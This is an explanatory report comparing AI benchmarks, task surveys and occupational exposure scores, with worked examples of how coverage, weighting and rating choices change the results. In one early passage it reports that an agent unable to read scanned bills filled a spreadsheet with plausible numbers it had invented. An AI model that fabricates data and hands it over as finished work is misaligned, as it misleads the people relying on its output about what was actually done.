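Some of these substitutions are more convincing than others. The study lists preparing and distributing invoices, a duty of legal secretaries, under computation and administration, and one of the four tasks for that skill is matching invoices. Success on that task is probably some evidence of how well a system would handle a legal secretary's billing. The study lists the drafting of judicial opinions by law clerks under writing, but the two writing tasks are the quarterly report and a job description for new graduates. A system could write both well without being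 able to apply a precedent.

The researchers left out two skill groups, communication and decision-making, because they wanted to study agents working alone. Benchmarks in general also neglect these skills, so the shared-skills approach leaves the same gap. The researchers also say that their tasks don't capture the full diversity of real working contexts.

The study also gives an example of how a skill label can hide what makes a task hard. An agent that had to extract figures from scanned bills could not read the scans, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers it had made up. The task would have had the same skill label if the bills had arrived as a spreadsheet, and the agent might then have succeeded. The agents date from 2025, and current ones may read scans without trouble.

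### Does success carry over?

The study compares agents with people on the same 16 tasks, so it assumes, without testing, that success carries over between occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) come nearest to a direct test in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They used O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as "Maintain medical records", many of which are shared by several occupations. In public collections of 4.5 million chatbot conversations, they found at least 50 suitable user requests for only 143 of these activities.

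To learn about activities without enough real requests, the researchers had a language model play the part of workers and write requests for 20 of those activities, chosen at random, and for 20 of the 143 that had enough. Another model then judged whether each system's answers were better or worse than those of a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The rankings of systems on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.86.

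The correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that the better system on one set of activities is usually the better system on another, but not that a system succeeds equally often on both. Three systems could score 90%, 80% and 70% on one activity and 30%, 20% and 10% on another, and the correlation would be 1. The correlation is therefore of some use to anyone choosing between two systems for an untested job, but it doesn't help to estimate *u*.

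Part of the agreement may also arise because the same procedure produced both sets of requests, and every request had to be answerable from the text supplied. Wan and colleagues compared the rankings on real and synthetic requests for the 20 activities that had both, and the average correlation was only 0.67. The source of the requests may therefore affect the ranking more than the activity does. The average correlation between synthetic tests for 43 occupations and GDPval's scores for the same occupations was also 0.67. This comparison is harder and more relevant because GDPval's tasks require finished work products, and it shows some agreement, though a loose one.

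Agents' success varies with the kind of work. Wang and colleagues collected records of agents' attempts at benchmark tasks and counted the steps in each piece of work. Agents did best on self-contained activities, such as analysing information or producing a document, and struggled more with finding information and coordinating with others. Even in software engineering, one of their strongest fields, success fell sharply as the number of steps rose. A skill an agent shows on a short task may therefore not carry over to a long task in the same occupation. However, different benchmarks tested different agents, so some of the variation between fields may come from the agents rather than the work.

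Another test is whether a model built for one kind of work improves at another. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* introduces BusinessCaseBench, which has 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A language model grades each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is much larger than its predecessors and marketed especially for software engineering, earned 88.0% of the available credit, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4%. Fable 5 met every item on the checklist for 50.9% of questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 49.6%, so being near the maximum score does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

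This suggests that gains in programming don't necessarily carry over to business analysis, but it is only one comparison, and noisy grading could hide a modest improvement. In a check of ten answers, the correlation between automatic and human scores was only 0.54.

### When one activity stands for a whole occupation

The same problem arises within a single occupation. BusinessCaseBench links its questions to O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than its detailed work activities, and then to the occupations that involve them. Actuarial analysts receive a score of 0.93, averaged over three leading models of early 2026. The score comes from 13 questions on one of the occupation's six relevant activities.

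Purchasing agents and market research analysts, like actuarial analysts, score 0.93 from 13 questions, and so does the activity "Analyze data to improve operations". The three occupations almost certainly share the same 13 questions, which would mean that the benchmark measured one activity, reported the result under three job titles, and contains no separate evidence about actuarial analysts.

If the six activities took equal time and we treated the score as a success rate, the success rate across an actuarial analyst's work could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Scores on the five untested activities could easily differ from the score on the tested one. Across the 29 activities with at least three questions, average scores range from 71% for identifying business opportunities to 100% for explaining financial information, though the first average is based on four questions and the second on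 three.

More questions don't solve the problem if they concern the same activity. Purchasing coordinators score 0.83 from 117 questions, but those questions concern only one of ten relevant activities, so the same calculation gives a range of 8% to 98%.

Complete coverage of activities can mislead too. The benchmark covers both activities it treats as relevant to compensation analysts, with 136 questions and a score of 0.88, so the formula would give a single figure of 88% with no range. But only 22 of the benchmark's 615 questions come from cases in human resource management, so most of the 136 must concern other fields. Advising a carmaker on strategy and advising a hospital on pay can share an activity label. The 88% is a good estimate for compensation analysts only if AI does equally well at both.

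The score also includes partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 88.4% across all 615 questions, but only 49.6% if an answer must meet every item on the checklist. If *s* is meant to measure work that needs no correction, the lower figure is the better one to use, and it would nearly halve the lower end of any range.

BusinessCaseBench is fairly open about these gaps. Its chart separates occupations with high, medium and low coverage and shows the number of questions and relevant activities beside each score, so a reader who copies only the 0.93 loses that information.

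Field labels don't help much in predicting results on new cases either. When the researchers used only the discipline, such as finance or marketing, to predict scores on cases they had held back, the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the overall average every time. Within the benchmark, knowing which case a question came from helped much more, because difficulty depended heavily on the details of the case. For an untested finance case, the overall average is therefore about as good a guess as the finance average. This offers some support for extrapolating from one business school case to another, but not from those cases to the rest of a job.

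### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Weighting categories by employment or working hours, as with merged scores, can correct for a benchmark that has too many tasks of one kind.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 software tasks, of which AI passes 80%, and 100 office tasks, of which it passes 50%. The average pass rate across all 1,000 tasks is 77%. Suppose also that software work takes up 10% of hours in the economy, other office work 30%, and care and construction the remaining 60%. Weighting the two tested categories by their hours gives (10 × 80% + 30 × 50%) ÷ 40, or 57.5%. This is a better estimate for computer work than 77% because it weights software by its share of working hours instead of its share of benchmark tasks.

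The 57.5% still contains no information about care and construction. Using it for the whole economy assumes that AI would also succeed on 57.5% of the work in fields such as nursing and bricklaying. Counting the untested work as failure gives 23%, and counting it as success gives 83%. No choice of weights can decide between these figures, because the untested work has no scores to weight. On Mercor's map, six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations.

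The same gap can exist inside a category that looks well tested. If every legal task in a benchmark is a lawyer's task, giving the Legal family its correct share of working hours only gives the lawyers' result more weight and adds no information about court reporters. Weights based on hours are better than weights based on employment when workers divide their time unevenly between duties, but they also require at least one result for every duty that matters.

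New tasks from the untested work would help far more than new weights. If researchers drew 92 tasks at random from the untested 90% of hours, they could estimate *u* to within about 10 points. With *c* and *s* known, the range for all work would shrink from 90 points to about 18. But a random draw would include bedside care, roofing and settlement talks. If researchers dropped these because they don't fit the test, they would again have a sample of work that is easy to test. The MIT FutureTech survey came closest to such a draw, but its screens removed 39% of O*NET's task statements before any worker saw them.

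## How are exposure scores built, and why do they disagree?

Benchmarks don't test most work, so researchers who want a score for every occupation usually estimate exposure from judgements about each job's duties or from signs that people already use AI to do them. Almost every US occupation now has several such scores, and for some jobs they differ by 40 points.

### The early indices

In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published probabilities of automation for 702 occupations. They hand-labelled some occupations as automatable or not, and trained a statistical model to estimate the rest. They scored each occupation as a whole. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada argue in *AI-OCI* (2025) that this approach is better suited to a technology that replaces workers than to one that takes over some duties and helps with others.

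Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with that of job tasks, and scored occupations higher the more the two overlapped. Patents are imperfect evidence of what AI can do, because inventors also patent things that never work well. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans instead linked what AI systems had been shown to do with the human abilities each occupation requires, so a job that depends heavily on abilities AI can imitate gets a high score.

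Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada's own index measures how similar in meaning job tasks are to descriptions of what AI can do. They had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write the descriptions, which gave them 338 capabilities after they removed duplicates. Software then scored each O*NET task by its similarity to the closest capability, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. The index is quick to update, but it only compares sentences, so a task can match a capability that AI has only weakly as closely as one that AI performs well.

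Other researchers decide in advance which kinds of work are susceptible to AI. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) describes an index that measures how important and how intensive 16 kinds of AI-susceptible task are in each occupation. The choice of those 16 determines much of how occupations rank.

### Could AI halve the time?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more concrete question about each task. Could a worker with access to a large language model finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality? They counted quality as the same if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

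- **E0:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could cut the time by at least half.
- **E2:** the model alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could. Raters marked tasks that need image tools separately, and the researchers then counted these as E2.

The researchers call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task on which AI saves 30% is presumably labeled E0, even though that saving is more than minimal. A lower threshold can greatly increase the number of tasks counted as exposed. GPT-4 judged that 63% of task statements met the 10% threshold used by Mertens and colleagues, but it gave only 14% of tasks the E1 label in the study by Eloundou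 and colleagues. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap.

Three occupation scores come from the same labels. They differ only in how much an E2 task counts:

- α = share of tasks labelled E1
- β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2
- ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 task statements: four are E1, eight are E2 and eight are E0. Then α = 4/20 = 0.2, β = (4 + 0.5 × 8)/20 = 0.4, and ζ = (4 + 8)/20 = 0.6. The half weight in β reflects the extra investment that E2 tasks need before anyone saves time on them.

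A β of 0.4 doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of the job or save 40% of the worker's time. If the 20 tasks took equally long, cutting the time for the four E1 tasks by at least half would save at least 10% of the working day, and doing the same for all 12 exposed tasks would save at least 30%. The labels also don't show whether AI would help a worker or replace them.

For their main occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET classes as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. In the example, suppose ten tasks are core, including all four E1 tasks, and all eight E2 tasks are supplemental. The total weight is then 30. α rises to 8/30, or 0.27, ζ falls to 16/30, or 0.53, and β happens to stay at 0.4.

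The choice among the three scores affects the headline result far more, even though all three describe the same technology and jobs. Using the human labels, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 3% of US workers have over half of their tasks exposed under α, and up to 49% have at least half exposed under ζ. The most quoted figure, 19%, comes from β.

### How reliable the labels are

The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, applied the test alongside contractors who had reviewed language models' output for the company. These human raters knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. GPT-4 also labelled all the tasks, following slightly different instructions.

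Human raters mostly labelled O*NET's shared detailed work activities, often without knowing which occupation was involved. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cage workers, who cash cheques for customers in person, and online merchants, who confirm orders by email. AI could plainly help the merchants more, but a rater who saw only the activity had to give one answer for both. GPT-4 saw each task with its occupation, so some disagreement between GPT-4 and the human raters came from what they were shown.

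GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave the label to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by labeling at random at those rates. The correlation between their E1 labels was just 0.22, compared with 0.65 for ζ. People and GPT-4 therefore broadly agreed on which tasks AI could eventually speed up, but agreed much less on which ones a chatbot could speed up alone. GPT-4's labels also varied with the instructions. When the researchers gave it a second version, the correlation between its two sets of E1 labels was 0.61.

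Raters tended to disagree about tasks where time isn't the only obstacle, such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and counselling and decisions, where rules or custom call for human judgement. They also disagreed about tasks such as making reservations, which older software can already automate. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of these errors, and human and GPT-4 scores match fairly well for whole occupations.

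### What has changed since 2023

Raters were asked about a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5-generation models. Image abilities counted as additional software, and most software that would justify an E2 label did not yet exist. Much of it now does. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models can work on their own for hours in products such as Claude Code, a programming agent. β's half weight is out of date for tasks that such products already handle. Some E0 labels are probably wrong by now too, but identifying them would require rating the tasks again.

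*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same method to more recent models and got notably different scores. The 2023 labels are still widely used, however. Bick and colleagues use them for their own comparisons, and Anthropic bases its usage measure on them. A score published in 2026 can therefore include judgements about what AI could do in 2023.

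### Scores from conversations with chatbots

Researchers at AI companies can see what people ask for. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft used about 200,000 US conversations with Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

GPT-4o matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for the user's goal and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a leaking valve, for example, the user's goal is a repair, but Copilot only explains. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. Matching the two separately lets Tomlinson and colleagues distinguish jobs that AI mostly assists from jobs whose activities it performs itself.

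Their applicability score for an occupation adds up four numbers multiplied together for each of its activities:

score = sum of ( covered × completion × scope × weight )

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted, as judged by a language model. Scope is the share in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, adjust the AI-action score for physical tasks, and average the two.

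In an invented example, writing reports accounts for 60% of an occupation's weight and inspecting equipment for 40%. People often use Copilot to write reports, it completes 80% of those requests, and half of them show at least moderate scope. Report writing therefore contributes 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. Hardly anyone asks about inspections, so they contribute nothing and the occupation's score is 0.24. If inspection requests had just passed the 0.05% threshold, with the same completion and scope rates, the score would have been 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues say that, for this reason, comparisons between occupations mean more than the scores themselves.

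Matching conversations to activities is difficult even for people. The researchers checked 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between a person and the model. Despite this noise, the finished scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues when occupations are weighted by employment. That is close agreement for methods that use such different evidence, though both rely on O*NET.

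Anthropic calls its measure "observed exposure". A task counts if it is feasible for a language model, with or without extra software, according to the 2023 labels, and if there is enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use, where Claude does the task with little human involvement, gets full weight, and collaborative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of the worker's time each task takes. For example, if a worker spends half their time on a task that people have Claude automate, 30% on one that people do together with Claude, and 20% on one with no use, observed exposure is 50% + 15%, or 65%.

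Observed exposure is far lower than theoretical exposure, at 33% compared with 94% in computer and mathematical occupations. Thirty per cent of US workers are in occupations with an observed score of zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Some tasks score zero for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic considers that plausible, but it hasn't seen anyone use Claude for it. Pharmacies may use another system, or the law may not allow it.

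Observed exposure can also miss use because it filters tasks by the 2023 labels. A task that the raters labeled E0 adds nothing to the score, however often people now use Claude for it. The loss is probably small so far, since such tasks made up only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic examined.

Anthropic's newest measures, from June 2026, come from a survey that asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own today ("reported exposure") and what share it would do in 12 months ("anticipated exposure"). About 9,700 people answered and had enough Claude sessions to be included. Reported exposure is generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for 12 months ahead than for today.

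Workers know their own jobs better than a contractor or GPT-4 does, but these respondents were not typical of the US workforce. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated AI's share of their work to be about ten points lower than people in their first year did, so a score built from these answers depends on how experienced the respondents are.

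### What a national survey found

Chat records leave out people who never use a chatbot. Bick and colleagues avoid this problem by surveying about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in each round, and they combined four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker gave their occupation and saw its ten most important O*NET work activities. They ticked the ones they do, then the ones they regularly use generative AI for.

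By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six exceeded 70%. The highest rate for any individual activity was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, so even there a large minority of workers did the task without AI.

Much of the variation in AI use is between workers rather than between tasks. The activity alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the activity and the worker together explain 44%. Two workers with the same duties have the same exposure score, even though one may use AI for everything and the other for nothing.

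Bick and colleagues also compared adoption with six exposure scores across occupations. One of the scores, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, rates suitability for an earlier generation of machine learning.

| Exposure score | Correlation with adoption | Variation in adoption explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | 0.73 | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 0.70 | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 0.63 | 40% |
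| Webb (2020) | 0.48 | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 0.21 | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.08 | 1% |

The index by Felten and colleagues predates ChatGPT and still does best, so a newer score isn't necessarily a better guide. α does surprisingly badly, given that it was meant to capture what a chatbot could do without further investment. This may be partly because raters agreed least on its labels.

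The survey has its own weaknesses. It misses AI that people use without noticing, such as automatic writing suggestions, and leaves out duties beyond an occupation's top ten. It counts a worker who uses AI for one task the same as one who uses it all day. Some occupations also had few respondents, as the minimum for inclusion was 20. The survey's most surprising result is that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI at work, when their exposure score would suggest about 20%. With a sample as small as 20, the true rate could easily be 20 points lower than the survey's figure. The largest gaps between survey results and exposure scores are also more likely than others to be due to chance.

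### Why chat records point to the wrong occupations

Bick and colleagues also used the survey to check the chat-based measures. They compared its task figures with those from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the correlation between every pair of the four sources was below 0.4.

They trace much of this to how software classifies chats. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Most people edit as part of something else. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a brief is drafting a legal document, but the chat contains a request to improve some text and usually doesn't show that a lawyer sent it. The classifier therefore labels it as editing, and any occupation score built from that label credits the use to people such as editors.

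Generic activities account for much of the recorded use in this way. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data and 22% in the survey. Some of that difference may be real, because chat records count conversations and the survey counts people. Someone who has ChatGPT polish 40 emails a week adds 40 conversations to the chat data but ticks the task only once in the survey. But heavy users can hardly explain why so much use is assigned to an activity that so few occupations list.

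Microsoft's score is partly protected from classification errors because it treats all activities above 0.05% of use alike, so editing counts the same at 1% of conversations as at 15%. But if the classifier keeps labeling legal drafting as editing, the drafting activity may never reach the threshold.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined the scores

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combine five existing sources, some theoretical and some based on observed use. The Bureau turned each source's scores into percentile ranks, filled in missing values, took medians, and used a clustering method to sort occupations into four groups.

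Ranks let us combine sources that use different units, but they discard the size of the scores. Suppose five sources place an occupation at the 95th, 90th, 85th, 45th and 40th percentiles. The median is 85, so the occupation looks highly exposed, and no different from one that all five sources place at the 85th percentile. The median is a sensible choice when one source is badly wrong. It's less helpful when the sources measure different things, because it hides disagreement that is informative.

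The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its categories don't show how likely an occupation is to adopt AI, how many workers AI will replace, or how productivity will change. They also don't separate automation from assistance. The categories are purely relative, so being in the top group means only that an occupation ranks above others. If AI could do twice as much of every job, the categories would stay the same.

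The Bureau also warns that its theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that its usage sources may lean towards early adopters. Part of the evidence behind this 2026 government classification is therefore as old as the labels by Eloundou and colleagues, though readers may take the classification as a current assessment of AI. All five sources treat a job as a bundle of independent parts, but in a real job, one part that AI can't do may delay all the others.

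### Two occupations, three answers

The measures can differ widely, as they do for data entry keyers and customer service representatives. The first column of figures gives the adoption rate that Bick and colleagues would predict from an occupation's ζ score, given the usual relationship between ζ and adoption.

| Occupation | Use predicted from ζ | Use reported by workers | Anthropic's observed exposure |
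|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% | 67% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% | Between 67% and 75% |

The first two columns differ mainly because one measures potential use of AI and the other measures actual use. The ζ score assumes that the right software exists and that workers are free to use it. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers often face fixed procedures, limits on the use of confidential data and little reward for working faster. They found the same pattern among receptionists, bank tellers and medical secretaries. The age of the labels, which date from 2023, may also contribute a little, but newer labels would probably show AI as more capable and widen the gap.

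The gap of about 40 points between the last two columns is harder to explain, since both are based on use and cover roughly the same period. The most likely explanation is that they count different users. Bick and colleagues ask workers whether they use AI. Anthropic includes requests that firms' software sends to Claude automatically, and it says the main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in those requests. If a company has Claude answer its customers directly, observed exposure goes up, while the remaining representatives can truthfully say they don't use AI. The same applies to a firm whose software reads invoices without a data entry keyer.

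Scores also depend on the rater. A model given only a request to copy figures from receipts into a table will probably match it to data entry, even if an accountant sent it. This is the same problem as with editing, and it would inflate the score for data entry keyers.

Task weights probably raise the keyers' score further. Anthropic weights tasks by time, and it identifies reading source documents and entering the data as the keyers' primary task, with significant automation. Weights can't explain the low survey figure, though, because the survey counts a worker who uses AI for just one task as a user. In other occupations, weights can change the score a great deal. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives barbers reasonably high exposure because it ignores how important each task is to the job.

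For computer programmers, the two usage measures nearly agree. Anthropic puts their observed exposure at 75%, and 81% of them told Bick and colleagues that they use AI at work. Programmers largely choose their own tools and send many of the requests themselves, so counting tasks and counting workers gives similar results. The units still differ, since Anthropic's figure is a weighted share of a job and Bick and colleagues' figure is a share of people.

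A simple formula in the paper by Bick and colleagues helps to keep these quantities apart. For each task, the gain in the economy's productivity is:

share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain for those who do

If a task is 2% of all work, half of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 40% more productive, the economy gains 0.4%. Eloundou and colleagues estimated whether the productivity gain is large, while the survey measures how many people use AI. A data entry task can score high on one and low on the other without either figure being wrong. Whether any of these scores predicts changes in jobs or pay is a separate question.

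### Exposure beside coverage

Exposure scores can cover every occupation that has a task list, because building them doesn't require testing an AI system. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 19,265 tasks in the O*NET release they used, about 21 times the number that benchmarks cover on Mercor's map.

Theoretical exposure scores have that breadth, but they are predictions. Researchers could test an E1 label by timing workers on the task with and without a language model and comparing the quality of the work, but the raters didn't do this. Benchmarks don't test this directly either, because they mostly grade what an AI system produces alone. A lawyer might still save half a day by starting from a draft that failed the grading, or save no time with one that passed if every line has to be checked. A poor benchmark result is therefore some evidence against an E1 label, but it doesn't refute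 it.

Usage measures fall somewhere in between. They record real requests to real systems, but users choose what to ask and tend to stop asking for things that didn't work. A benchmark maker can make sure that hard duties are tested fairly, but nobody does this for usage data.

A zero means something different in each source. An E0 label means a rater thought AI would save little or no time on the task. In Anthropic's data, a zero means that too few people used Claude for the task or that the 2023 raters had already ruled it out. On Mercor's map, it means the task had fewer than five prompts. A researcher who combines the three in one spreadsheet should keep these zeros in separate columns.

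## Does a high score in an occupation mean its work can be automated?

A benchmark score is firmer evidence about an occupation than an exposure rating because it comes from an AI system's attempts at actual tasks. But the score is a share of test items, and a job includes a lot of work that no one has turned into test items. A system that succeeds on 74% of an occupation's benchmark tasks may be able to automate much less than 74% of the work. If the benchmark tasks are harder than the job's everyday work, the system may be able to automate more than 74%.

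### What each score counts

In GDPval, an expert in the occupation compares two pieces of work for the same request, one by an AI system and one by a human professional, without knowing which is which. The expert picks the better one or calls a tie, and the usual score is the share of comparisons the system wins or ties. At the launch in September 2025, the best score was 47.6%, which Hua and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues puts the top model at about 74%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report a matching result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties) in their review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

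Counting ties as successes raises the scores of both sides. If two equally good experts competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and so score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore about 17 points above parity, not 24. The score is also relative, so the system can win with unusable work when both submissions are poor and lose with usable work when both are excellent.

Models released since then have mostly been ranked in other ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has adapted GDPval's public tasks to compare AI systems with one another, using Elo ratings like those in chess. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Brand and Burnham point out that this version includes no human work, so its ratings can't be converted into a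 success rate against experts. The 74% figure is for a model that is now several generations old, and the current figure could well be higher.

The Remote Labor Index instead has evaluators compare an agent's whole project with the one the freelancer delivered. They decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators mark each project as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet or exceed it. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. If that figure dates from the early results, it is weaker evidence of consistent judgment than it seems, because two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would both fail nearly everything and so agree about 95% of the time.

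The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that developed the benchmark with Scale Labs. Press reports such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The press figure corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and counting the 22 missing projects as failures would lower it to 14.6%. The 15.8% presumably reflects a later revision.

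These differences hardly matter now, because the July record lasted only about four months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a rate of 41.3% for that model, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate equals about 99 of 240 projects, compared with six at the benchmark's launch. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) dates the result to 9 November and rightly warns against reading it as the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove.

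Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Agents' Last Exam with 45.9%, the share of tasks it completed fully, as judged by scripts that compare its output with a hidden reference. Snorkel AI also publishes an average score that includes partial credit, on which the model gets 77.4%. If every passed task earned full marks, the failed ones must have earned about 58% on average. A typical failure was therefore partly correct, which could help a specialist who takes over the task but may not help a firm that wants to leave it to the agent.

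### How success varies between job families

The MIT FutureTech survey covers far more kinds of work than these three benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues asked workers to rate each answer from 1 to 9 as a hypothetical manager would. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and 4 to 6 mean it needs edits. A 7 means it is "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior. If 7 or above counts as a success, as it does in the survey, the models succeeded about 60% of the time across more than 17,000 ratings.

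They also estimated how success changes with *T*, the time a person would need for the task:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(*T*)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A negative β means longer tasks are harder for AI. Over the whole sample, β is −0.31, so making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate to about 52%. The table gives results for six of the 22 job families.

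| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Effect of a task ten times longer, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | No clear effect |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | Falls by 8 points |
| Architecture and Engineering | 580 | 52.8% | Falls by 11 points |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% | Falls by 6 points |
| Personal Care and Service | 485 | 68.9% | Falls by 23 points |
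| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 120 | 72.5% | No clear effect |

Success clearly declines with task length in only six families. For the rest, the data are often too thin to tell. In legal work the estimate of β is almost zero, but its margin of error runs from a 17-point fall to a 13-point rise. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes. Outside software, then, how long a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it.

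The success rates are averages over more than 40 models, including old ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the best current systems would presumably score higher than the 47% reported for legal work. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

The quality standard affects the success rate as much as the choice of model does. For a one-hour task, the fitted curves give a success rate of roughly 63% if the work must be minimally sufficient, 52% if it must be average and 28% if it must be superior. The same ratings therefore suggest much less potential for automation at a law firm that sells superior work than at one that needs a passable first draft.

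### Why repair scored higher than law

The study doesn't show that AI is better at repairing machines than at legal work. Its scenarios were text-only, so they could include writing an estimate for replacing a boiler but not the replacement itself.

The initial screen for time savings removed most repair work before anyone tested a model. It appears to have kept about 29% of the task statements in installation, maintenance and repair, compared with about 85% in legal occupations. If we count every rejected statement as something AI can't do, the success rate falls from 72.5% to about 21% in repair and from 46.8% to about 40% in law, which reverses their order. Both figures are crude because the remaining tasks may also involve physical work that the written scenarios leave out, which would lower the repair figure further.

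The repair sample is also small: its 120 ratings cover only about 24 scenarios, because five models answered each one. If we treat the number of scenarios as the sample size, the plausible range is roughly 53% to 86% for repair and 34% to 60% for law, which has about 50 scenarios. These ranges overlap slightly, and they don't account for uncertainty about what the scenarios represent.

### Finding the context and working out what is wanted

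Benchmark tasks usually come with everything needed to do them. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the relevant files and little else, which is fairly realistic for freelance projects but much less so for office work. APEX-Agents includes more irrelevant material. In one task, the agent has to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law, and the folder also holds files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files may explain some of that gap, but the benchmarks are also graded differently, and Mercor refined the APEX-Agents tasks to make them hard for models.

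In all three benchmarks, the agent reads a fixed request, works alone and hands in a result. A person given a vague request can ask what it is for, show the client a rough version and find out that they wanted something else. Brand and Burnham also mention company policies and strategy, which an employee has to follow even when the request doesn't repeat them. For example, an agent could write an otherwise excellent proposal that offers a discount the company never gives.

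Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. An early attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, covered three tasks, mostly from one researcher's job, and the AI agents failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the idea to five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to employees.

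The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading items on average. Hong and colleagues count work of that quality as a failure, because they would reject it or send it back if it came from a colleague. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the job, since the items they met may be the easy ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

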